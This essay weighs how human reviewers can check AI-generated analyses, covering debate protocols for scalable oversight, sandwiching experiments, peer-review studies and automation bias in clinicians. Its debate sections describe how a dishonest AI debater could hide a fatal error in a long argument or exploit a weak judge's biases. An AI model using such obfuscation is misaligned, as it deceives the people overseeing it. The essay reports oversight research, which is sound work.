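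A layperson would find it harder to judge a dispute over whether the nurses prevented admissions by catching medication errors. Suppose A cites an 81-year-old patient who was taking two blood pressure medicines that do the same job, until a nurse noticed. A says the patient would otherwise have fallen and gone to hospital. B answers that the patient's blood pressure was only slightly low. The judge can look up the blood pressure, but no record shows what would have happened without the nurse. A clinician who has treated many such patients can make a reasonable estimate, while a layperson can only go by which system sounds more convincing.

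The debate has still saved work, because the insurer can now ask a clinician one precise question instead of sending twelve pages. The judge can also leave the matter open. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a system that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. But they warn that debate would be useless if a system could always win by arguing that nobody can know.

Clinicians often weigh many weak signs together, while a debate follows one line of argument. One system could summarise all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues think this works when the pieces combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but aren't sure it works in general.

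### Choosing and training judges

Irving and Askell suspect that debaters would help good judges improve but would learn to exploit the biases of poor ones. Debate would then work only if the judge's ability were above some threshold. They call this an intuition and say that they don't know which side of the threshold most people are on.

Majority votes have a threshold of this kind. With 11 independent judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

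To find people above the threshold, Irving and Askell propose a search for "superjudges". They take the idea from forecasting research, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals for years. An organisation could compare candidates' verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or known experts. It could also try to improve candidates' judgment through practice, peer review or training in argument mapping.

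Subject expertise may be a poor guide to who judges well. Irving and Askell cite evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts, and they suggest that skill at evaluating arguments could carry over between fields even where knowledge doesn't. This suggestion is close to the opposite of Ballantyne's warning about experts who leave their own field, but it is a hypothesis, and Irving and Askell call for social scientists to test it.

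Proponents of this view also say that the judge needs some facts to check. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge hasn't, the judge can't work out from their arguments alone which side came up.

In one of their own informal trials, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a question in front of a layperson, who picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding and so couldn't correct it. In a second debate, on quantum computing, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest debater. Two debates can't show that the questions made the difference, but letting a reviewer ask them takes little effort.

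### Sandwiching

If nobody can answer a question without the AI system, nobody can tell whether a procedure led the judge to the right answer. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposes to test procedures on easier tasks, where the AI system is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. The experimenters help the less capable group and see whether it can match the judgements of the more capable one. Cotra calls this sandwiching and gives three examples:

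- People who can't program try to match expert software engineers in training an AI system to write short functions.
- People who know little about economics or physics try to match specialists in training one to answer long questions.
- People who speak only English or only French, perhaps with a dictionary, try to match bilingual people in training one to translate.

Sandwiching still needs experts, because the results are checked against their answers. But the experts have to stay out of the procedure itself. In the comments on her post, Cotra agreed with a reader that no data from the experts should enter the training process. Otherwise the experiment would show only that non-experts do well with an expert's help.

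Michael (2024) argues in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that if a procedure raises non-experts to the level of experts, that is some evidence that it could raise experts above their own level. Cotra likewise expects that if a method has worked in several fields and for people of different abilities, it will keep working when AI becomes slightly better than the best humans. This is a reasonable guess for a small step beyond expert level, but much less so for a large one.

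Good test material is hard to find, so many experiments use stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the "expert" has read and the "non-expert" hasn't. According to Michael, human judges who hadn't read the story did better with debate than with consultancy. But anyone can become this kind of expert in an afternoon, whereas Collins needed years of conversation to become fluent in gravitational-wave physics. Even if a procedure makes up for not having read a story, it may not make up for a lack of clinical experience.

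One commenter on Cotra's post objects that businesses have faced the sandwich problem for centuries. An owner who knows what a contract should achieve, but not the law, relies on a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. The commenter expects an owner who is also a legal expert to get a much better contract than the two of them together. Debate would at least give the owner a second lawyer of equal ability whose only job is to find faults in the first one's draft, and most clients don't have that.

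### Errors that nobody can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Both sides knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. The honest debater could only say that each step had a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

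They illustrate it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is so hard that a common form of encryption relies on that difficulty. A dishonest system can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains none. The honest system can show that at least one of these claims is false but can't identify which. In the count of admissions, by contrast, System B could always find the wrong half because it could count the records itself.

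Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding the error, and if the judge misses it, the argument looks sound.

A judge might learn to distrust the argument about factors, since it depends on a search known to be hard. The physics arguments gave the judge no similar reason for distrust, because honest ones were long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments that were less than half written out and already had about 30 steps each. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which they think is probably unreasonable.

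The problem also weakens the complexity result. If the debaters have limited computing power, debate can settle only the questions in a class called MA, instead of all those in PSPACE. MA roughly contains the questions with a proof short enough for the judge to check with some help from random sampling.

Barnes and Christiano think that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they can't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Experts use concepts that shorten the argument, and they may trust those concepts from experience rather than proof. This is the tacit knowledge that Collins and Evans describe. An experienced clinician may be right to doubt that medicine reviews could cut admissions by 30% within a year, yet be unable to win a debate about it in front of the insurer's managers.

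### The prover-estimator reply

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offered a partial solution, a form of debate that the honest side can win with limited computing power. But the systems have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, which gives up much of the benefit of narrowing. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the narrowing and give the two systems different jobs:

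1. The prover states an answer and breaks the argument for it into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim down in turn, and they repeat the process until they reach a question that a person can answer.
5. The person answers it. If the prover named the right direction, it gains points in proportion to the estimator's error. If not, it loses them.

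The prover can also gain points along the way if the estimator's probabilities in one round don't fit those in the round before.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, so the prover gains very little by hiding it where neither system can find it. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into five subclaims, one of them false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 20% chance of being the false one. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 20 percentage points. If the prover does the same again, the error in the next round is at most 4 points.

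An honest prover can win if it can correctly answer every subclaim in the argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion may change with probability at most *ρε*, where *ρ* should be small.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, where two-thirds of the studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. A 25% chance of error in each study can therefore be enough to overturn the claim with certainty, so *ρ* is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough, so *ρ* is 100.

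If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't tell correct unstable arguments from obfuscated ones. For mathematical proofs, which are probably affected most, they suggest having Lean check the mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest. The clinic report is better suited to the protocol because its conclusion rests on five claims, which limits *ρ* to 5 at the top level, although each claim might break down into less stable ones.

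The prover also has to split claims into only a few subclaims at a time. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

The mathematics is recent, and the main theorem originally contained an error. Three new co-authors found and fixed it for the July 2026 version. The theorem implies that training rewards honest answers on average, but it doesn't guarantee that a judge will be right about a particular report. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol with worst-case guarantees, but only for the same class of stable problems.

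Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume in their proof that the person's answer in the last round is correct, and they leave systematic human errors for future work. If the question in that round is whether an 81-year-old would have fallen without the nurse's visit, the insurer still needs a clinician to answer it.

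## Whether rank, degrees and experience predict who catches errors

An insurer that needs a clinician to settle the last step of a debate may have to choose between a professor, a consultant with thirty years in practice and a recently qualified doctor, all with the same licence. Most managers would probably pick the professor. Choosing by seniority makes sense only if senior people catch more errors than junior ones, and requiring sign-off from a qualified person works only if qualified people catch most errors. Medical journals have evidence on both points, because they use many reviewers and their editors can compare the results.

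### Credentials and the quality of reviews

Editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* rate every review from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (hard to improve). In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) compared these ratings with the reviewers' backgrounds. They surveyed 306 reviewers, who had written 2,856 reviews of 1,484 manuscripts in four years. On average, the reviewers had finished their specialist training almost 16 years earlier. Among them, 61% were associate or full professors, 57% had formal training in assessing research, and 31% had a degree in epidemiology or statistics.

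Hardly any of these characteristics predicted the ratings. Callaham and Tercier examined which reviewers wrote acceptable reviews (rated 3 or more) and which of those reviews were excellent (rated 4 or 5). Academic rank, training in assessing research and having led a funded project made no significant difference to either outcome. Reviewers from university-run hospitals did better on both. Reviewers who had judged grant applications were more likely to write acceptable reviews, and members of editorial boards were more likely to write excellent ones. Reviewers who had served on research ethics committees did worse, and Callaham and Tercier could not explain why. A statistics degree may have helped reviewers avoid unacceptable reviews, but the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.09).

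The paper's abstract also lists relative youth as a predictor, but in the results, reviewers ten years or less out of training do better only in the analysis that doesn't adjust for their other characteristics.

Even the statistically significant differences were small. The odds of an acceptable review were 1.85 times as high at university hospitals as elsewhere. Because about 93% of all reviews were acceptable, that odds ratio amounts to roughly 95% acceptable reviews from university hospitals and 91% from other places.

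Callaham and Tercier also measured how well all the characteristics together predicted a review's rating. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review picked at random, their statistical model would score the acceptable one higher about 52% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.52). For telling excellent reviews from the rest, the figure was about 53%. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

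Those areas are oddly low given the odds ratios in the same paper. An odds ratio of 1.85 for a characteristic that 57% of reviewers have should by itself give an area of about 0.58, though that would also be of little use to an editor.

Callaham and Tercier found only four earlier studies of the question:

- At the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, reviewers with high rank and a reputation as leaders wrote the lowest share of good reviews and most often refused to review at all.
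- At the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, reviewers under 40 and reviewers with training in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews of 420 manuscripts. Together these two characteristics explained 2% of the variance in quality, which leaves 98% to other causes. The time reviewers said they had spent did not predict quality.
- At a radiology journal, ratings fell with age, most steeply at 60, and had no significant association with academic rank.
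- Among 201 reviewers in internal medicine, those under 40 and those from leading American institutions did better, while academic rank, prolific publishing and senior leadership posts made no difference once the researchers controlled for other factors.

Only the last of these studies found a large effect. Reviewers had an 87% chance of writing a good review if they were under 40, came from a top institution, knew the editor personally and did not know who the authors were. Reviewers with none of these characteristics had a 7% chance. But only 4% of reviewers had all four, and only three editors did the ratings. Some of the difference may also come from editors rating people they know more kindly.

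Editors' ratings are an imperfect measure of whether a reviewer catches errors. An editor who hasn't noticed a fatal flaw can give a high score to a thorough, courteous review that also misses it. The reviewers at *Annals* were also a select group, because the journal stops using people who regularly get low scores. Comparing only people who have passed a test is a poor way to judge whether the test is useful. Entrance marks, for example, may hardly predict the grades of students whom a university admitted for their high marks. The study therefore gives an insurer little reason to prefer a professor to a junior doctor, but it doesn't show that a layperson would do as well as a doctor.

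### How many planted errors reviewers find

A planted-error study, in which researchers put known errors into a document, measures detection more directly. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 29–33%.

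Reviewers found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments that can make the groups differ from the start, more often than any other error. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers, who also found fewer errors overall. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that reviewers will catch most major errors, especially errors about the context of a study.

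These were qualified reviewers chosen by a leading journal. In the earlier example, where 200 of 1,000 claims were wrong, a reviewer who catches 30% of errors would let 140 through. About 15% of the claims that passed would be wrong, twice the share left by a reviewer who catches 70%. The comparison is rough because journal reviewers comment on a paper as a whole and may stop listing errors once they have enough to reject it. Journals also usually ask more than one reviewer. Two reviewers who each found 30% of the errors would together find 51% if their misses were independent, and less if they tended to miss the same errors.

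The reviewers differed a lot in how many errors they found. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, the standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of finding each of the nine errors, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4. Some reviewers must have been more skilled than others, or at least tried harder. The results from *Annals* suggest that an editor can't identify the better reviewers in advance from a CV. Callaham and Tercier advise journals to rate reviews routinely instead.

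### How little training helps

An organisation that can't easily pick out good reviewers could try to train them, but training had small effects on error detection in a study by Schroter and colleagues. The study compared reviewers who were trained face to face, reviewers who were given a package to study alone, and reviewers who had no training.

Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, reviewed ten randomised trials in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), the current summary of the evidence. It concluded that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews. In the one trial it found on error detection, with 418 reviewers, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane rates the certainty of that result as low. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably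 made little or no difference to how complete the papers were.

Longer, more personal help showed no clear benefit in one small trial. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, randomly assigned new reviewers at *Annals* to work with or without a mentor on their first three reviews. The mentors were among the journal's top 5% of reviewers. The 24 reviewers with a mentor averaged 3.5 on the editors' five-point scale, and the 22 without averaged 3.4. The trial was too small to rule out a gain of about half a point, and the mentored reviewers had contact with their mentors only 2.6 times on average. Houry and colleagues suspect that people need much more extensive coaching to learn this kind of work, with prompt feedback and a chance to practise again soon.

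A narrower task may be easier to teach. Chauvin and colleagues (2019) trained early-career researchers to use COBPeer, an online tool that checks whether a paper on a randomised trial reports what it should. These researchers were more likely than the journals' usual reviewers to detect inadequate reporting, which shows that people at the start of their careers can outperform established reviewers on a well-defined check. The result doesn't show that juniors with a tool would find more of the *BMJ* errors, because noticing that a paper leaves out how patients were randomised is simpler than noticing that it was done badly.

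### Degrees and a meaningless equation

The subject of a person's degree, rather than its level, may still help predict whether they catch errors. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree and had read research reports. Participants rated the quality of two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One described how foragers in the Torres Strait share food, and the other how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to one of them, chosen at random. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and contained an equation that made no sense in its new context.

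| Field of degree | Participants | Average change in rating with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

The equation raised ratings among people with degrees in the humanities, social science or "other" fields, but not among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Only 16 people had degrees in medicine, too few to tell whether it affected their ratings. Reading a lot of research gave no protection, since the equation swayed participants who had read over 100 reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100.

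Both abstracts came from the social sciences, so many of the people who were fooled had degrees closer to the subject than the people who weren't. Those who were fooled presumably didn't know enough mathematics to see that the equation was nonsense. Eriksson did not test this explanation and says that something else about the two groups could account for the difference.

The participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes of rating abstracts, and they were not looking for errors. A careful reviewer might have looked up the symbols. But the experiment fits Goldman's view that a degree is evidence only of what the examiners tested. Managers who ask for "someone with a PhD" to approve a report full of equations could get either kind of reader.

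### Experienced doctors and wrong AI advice

Reviewers of an AI-generated analysis usually read its conclusion before forming their own, which may make errors harder to notice. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in medicine, where they can show doctors a wrong AI reading of a scan and compare the doctors' answers with a known diagnosis.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a well-known experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on mammograms. The radiologists saw ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures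 were 80% and 20%.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used false alarms from a real commercial system. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without the system, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the system had wrongly flagged at least one aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). The table shows how often readers at each level were right about the mammograms and how often they were certain that a wrongly flagged vessel had no aneurysm.

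| Readers | Mammograms: right advice | Mammograms: wrong advice | Aneurysms: without AI | Aneurysms: with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments. In the aneurysm study, the false alarms had no significant effect on the most experienced readers, who were certified neuroradiologists, specialists in this kind of scan. The moderately experienced readers, certified radiologists without that further certificate, changed some of their ratings, though the shift could be due to chance. This is evidence that credentials help predict who catches errors, provided that they closely match the task. But there were only three readers at each level, and the neuroradiologists also had many more years of practice, so it is unclear how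 much the certificate itself matters.

The mammogram figures probably overstate how often radiologists go wrong in practice, because a clinic would soon stop using a system that gave wrong ratings 30% of the time. They are still relevant to checking AI-generated analyses, where error rates that high are plausible for some kinds of claim.

Less experienced readers also had more to gain from the AI system. The inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A hospital might reasonably accept some false alarms for that gain, but an organisation that wants a reviewer to catch the AI system's mistakes needs someone who can disagree with it.

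Responsibility for a result can make it harder to disagree with an AI system, because agreeing can be safer for the person who signs. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a finding by the AI system for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Liability may also make professionals more careful, as supporters of qualified sign-off expect.

Among pathologists, too, those with more experience relied less on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. About 7% of the time, experts changed a correct judgment to a wrong one after the system gave wrong advice. Experts who were more confident when working alone relied less on the system, while those who felt more confident when using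 it relied on it more. Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Relying less on an AI system helps only if the expert can tell when it is wrong. A senior doctor who ignored all its advice would also reject the correct advice, but would still appear independent on a measure of reliance.

#### Errors that consist in leaving something out

Reviewers find it harder to notice a finding that the AI system has missed than to catch a false alarm, which gives them something to examine. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases while researchers tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI system missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without its help and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many errors. But many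 serious faults in written analyses are also omissions, such as the missing control group in the clinic report, and an AI system that leaves something out will not flag the omission.

#### Whether experience with AI protects a reviewer

A 20-hour course in AI literacy was not enough to protect physicians from bad AI advice in one randomised trial. The 44 physicians, who had all completed the course, worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned significantly less well than the others. Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone in it had taken the course.

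Prior use of decision-support software made a modest difference in the experiment reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Seeing an AI system's predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points among 181 clinicians who had never used such software and by 9 points among 78 who had. When the system withheld some of its predictions, a method called selective prediction, the clinicians who had used such software recovered all 9 points, while the others recovered only 3 of their 12.

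How the AI system presents its answer may matter more than the reader's experience. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases, some with advice from GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The researchers left the model's errors in the advice. When the model listed five possible diagnoses and the top one was wrong, the radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63–80% of cases. When it gave a single diagnosis, or reasoned step by step to one, they repeated its errors in 25–31% of cases.

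Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanations also made the most accurate diagnoses overall, 12 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without AI. Part of the difference in how often the groups followed wrong advice may come from the cases, since the model got different ones wrong in different formats, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided. But the three groups had similar experience, so years of practice can't explain why one followed wrong advice more than twice as often as the others.

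*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. The effect was clearer in experienced clinicians than the researchers had expected. Before handing a clinician the report, an insurer could therefore ask how much the nurses' visits might plausibly reduce admissions.

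Some of this deference has little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy about equally in both cases. A senior reviewer who defers to a confident colleague may therefore defer to a confident report for the same reasons.

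Reviewers can also recognise the right answer and fail to act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation of breast imaging, trainees sometimes categorised a scan correctly despite a wrong risk estimate from an AI system. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the estimate. A reviewer of the clinic report could likewise notice that there was no control group and still approve the recommendation to extend the programme.

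### When experience produces skill

Experience improves some kinds of judgment. In the Singapore study *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), consultants working without AI classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly, compared with about 76% for junior and senior trainees. But in peer review, senior reviewers did no better than others, and in some studies they did worse.

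*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, argues that experience produces reliable intuition when two conditions hold. The work must contain regular patterns, so that the same signs tend to come before the same outcomes, and people must have enough practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those patterns. A person's own confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds. Kahneman and Klein agreed on the two conditions even though Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions within seconds, while Kahneman had studied experts whose confidence far exceeded their accuracy.

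The errors peer reviewers look for are often regular enough to learn, but reviewers get little feedback. Biased randomisation looks much the same in a heart trial and a cancer trial, so people could learn to recognise it, but a reviewer who misses it may never find out. Houry and colleagues note that journals give minimal feedback, long after the reviewer has finished thinking about the paper. A professor could review hundreds of papers and keep repeating the same oversights. Radiologists are better placed to learn from their mistakes, at least where someone tells them what a biopsy or a later scan revealed.

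Like the professor, most reviewers of AI-generated analyses will get little feedback unless somebody arranges it. An organisation could plant errors in some reports and tell reviewers the same day which ones they missed. The training trials don't show whether this would work, because they mostly tested short courses and occasional comments, not years of practice with quick feedback. Error patterns may also change when a developer releases a new AI system, making some of a reviewer's experience out of date.

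Experienced people can get difficult cases wrong even in a field where they have plenty of practice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), most of the physicians specialised in lung medicine and had a lot of clinical experience. Without AI advice, they chose the best treatment in 47.1% of 225 decisions about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers deliberately chose complex cases, so the figure doesn't measure performance in routine care.

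#### Experts who agree and are wrong

Fast feedback isn't enough if there is no stable pattern to learn. Companies often run A/B tests, which show two versions of a web page to different visitors at random and count which version leads to more sales or sign-ups. People who run these tests for a living see the results regularly. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, showed screenshots from 50 real tests to 15 practitioners with at least two years of experience and asked which version had won. Each version had won in half of the tests.

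The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, about the same as chance. When they were highly confident, they were right 49.3% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 picked the winner in 24 of the 50 tests.

They agreed with each other much more than with the results. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with one another averaged 0.53, and their agreement with the outcomes was −0.03. Dooskin estimates how much independent information the group contained. If *n* people's answers have a correlation of *ρ*, the group is worth about

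*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With 15 practitioners and a correlation of 0.54, this gives 1.8. Adding more of them would hardly help, because the number can never rise above 1/*ρ*, or about 1.9. Even 15 fully independent people would gain nothing from a vote if each of them were only guessing.

The practitioners apparently shared beliefs about what makes a good web page, but those beliefs did not predict what visitors would do. Dooskin found that the type of change on a page was also almost no help in predicting the winner, which suggests that a change that works on one site often fails on another. The practitioners had feedback, but their environment lacked the regularity that Kahneman and Klein describe.

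As the paper discloses, it comes from a company that sells AI predictions of A/B tests. The company therefore has an interest in showing that human experts do badly. Fifty tests are also too few to rule out that the practitioners are slightly better than chance. And they saw only screenshots, whereas at work they would know the product and its customers. But Dooskin cites an earlier contest in which more than 200 professionals predicted the results of eight real tests, with a prize for getting six right. They averaged 2.3 correct predictions, and nobody won the prize.

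A clinician who reviews the clinic report has both kinds of experience. Doctors often learn within days whether a new medicine has made a patient dizzy, and they see the same medicines cause the same problems in many patients. They rarely learn whether a programme prevented an admission, because nobody sees what would have happened without it. A clinician with twenty years in practice may therefore be very good at recognising a dangerous prescription and still be no better than a junior colleague at judging whether nurses' visits cut admissions by 30%.

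## Whether knowledge of the subject or of the method finds more errors

The clinician's difficulty with the nurses' visits has little to do with seniority. Working out what would have happened without a programme is a problem of research design, and most doctors, unlike statisticians and epidemiologists, aren't trained in that. Rank and years in practice may be poor predictors of who catches errors, and the right knowledge a good one. To test this, researchers have to vary what reviewers know and see how that affects the papers.

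### Adding a statistician to the reviewers

Medical journals send most papers to people who know the disease, and some add a statistician only if one of those reviewers asks for it. Greenwood and Freeman (2015), in *How to spot a statistical problem*, think this relies too heavily on the reviewers' own knowledge of statistics. They expect a subject reviewer to spot the worst statistical errors and miss the subtler ones. They recommend that reviewers ask for a statistician unless they can confirm that the design, analysis and interpretation are sound, rather than only when they notice a problem. Both are biostatisticians, and this is their opinion rather than a research finding.

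In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) tested the idea at a Spanish medical journal, *Medicina Clínica*. They randomly divided 129 papers into four groups. Every paper went to two clinical reviewers. The first group also got a statistical reviewer, the second got clinical reviewers with a reporting checklist (a list of what a paper should state), the third got both, and the fourth got neither. The 39 statistical reviewers were methods specialists by knowledge, but only 16 had a degree in statistics, while 13 had one in medicine.

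Two evaluators who didn't know which group each paper was in scored it on arrival and again after revision. They marked 36 questions from 1 to 5, so scores could range from 36 to 180. The average on arrival was 84.5. In the 115 papers with complete data, a statistical reviewer added 5.5 points to the improvement, roughly doubling it from about 4.6 to about 10. The checklist added 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. The revised papers still scored far below the maximum.

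The published 95% confidence interval for the statistician's effect, 4.3 to 6.7, looks too narrow. The improvements had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, which for 115 papers implies an interval of roughly 3 to 8. The wider interval still excludes zero.

The gains were largest where a statistician should help most. Quantitative methods improved by half a point on the five-point scale, clarity of reporting by almost as much, and study design by 0.4. Organisation and style also improved, which any careful third reader might have achieved. The trial's main weakness is that papers with a statistician had three reviewers and the others had two, and Cobo and colleagues accept that the extra person could explain the effect. Giving the comparison papers a third clinician would have shown whether it did. Cobo, a statistician, was also one of the two evaluators, so the scores may reflect what statisticians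 like to see in a paper.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined this trial with an earlier one, leaving out the papers with a checklist. Among the remaining 105 manuscripts, those with a statistical reviewer scored on average 0.58 standard deviations higher than those without one. If scores follow a bell curve, the average paper with a statistical reviewer scored higher than about 72% of papers without one. In a randomly chosen pair, one from each group, the paper with a statistical reviewer would score higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the reviewer made no difference.

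The interval around 0.58 runs from 0.19 to 0.98, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to large. Both trials came from the same journal and the same team, and the earlier one lost almost half its papers before the analysis. Still, Bruce and colleagues found no comparable improvement in manuscripts from checklists or in reviews from training. Adding a person who has the knowledge therefore looks more promising than trying to give it to the people already involved.

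Neither trial counted errors. The scale measures whether a paper describes its research fully and clearly enough for readers to judge it, so a badly designed study can score well if its authors describe the design honestly. An insurer therefore couldn't use these trials to estimate how many wrong claims a statistician strikes out.

### Retractions as evidence

Journals retract papers that turn out to be seriously wrong or fraudulent, so if statistical reviewers catch serious errors, the journals that use them might be expected to retract fewer papers. Horbach and Halffman (2018), in *The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications*, asked editors how their journals had reviewed papers since 2000 and matched the answers from 361 journals to a database of retractions. The last column of the table divides their counts.

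| How the journal checked statistics | Articles | Retracted | Retracted per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable in the journal's field | 117,953 | 193 | 16.4 |
| No special attention | 165,707 | 70 | 4.2 |
| Part of the ordinary reviewers' task | 498,283 | 348 | 7.0 |
| Additional specialist reviewer | 152,121 | 81 | 5.3 |

Journals with specialist statistical reviewers retracted fewer papers than average, but journals that gave statistics no special attention retracted fewer still. Horbach and Halffman conclude that their data provide no evidence that specialist statistical review works. They don't claim that it is ineffective, and their data could hardly have supported that claim.

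Papers in the Spanish trial were randomly assigned to get a statistician, whereas here the editors decided. A journal may have hired statisticians because its papers contain difficult statistics or because of an earlier embarrassment. The journals also publish in different fields, and some fields retract papers more readily than others. The highest rate in the table belongs to journals where statistics supposedly play no role, so many of the retractions must have causes other than statistical errors.

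Retractions are an ambiguous measure of review quality. A retraction means that reviewers missed an error, but also that somebody found it later and an editor was willing to act. A careless journal that never corrects anything would have no retractions. Only about a quarter of retractions follow from honest error without misconduct, and most papers with a poor analysis are never retracted, so a statistician could improve hundreds of papers without changing the count. A few unusual journals could also shift the rates considerably, because there were only 670 retractions among 833,172 articles and only 6% of the editors replied. The two small trials are better evidence of what a statistician adds to a paper, even though the retraction study is thousands of times larger.

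### Closeness to the subject in grant review

The best large studies on knowledge of the subject come from committees that award research grants. The members are all scientists, but their own work ranges from almost the same problem as the applicant's to something quite different.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Reviewers there were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Separating the two effects takes some care, and Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, an earlier draft of the paper, explains the reasoning with a simple model. A committee should fund a project if its expected quality is above *U*, the value of spending the money elsewhere. A reviewer from the same area can estimate the quality more accurately, but also gains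 a private benefit *B* if the area gets the money, and so recommends the project whenever its expected quality is above

*U* − *B*

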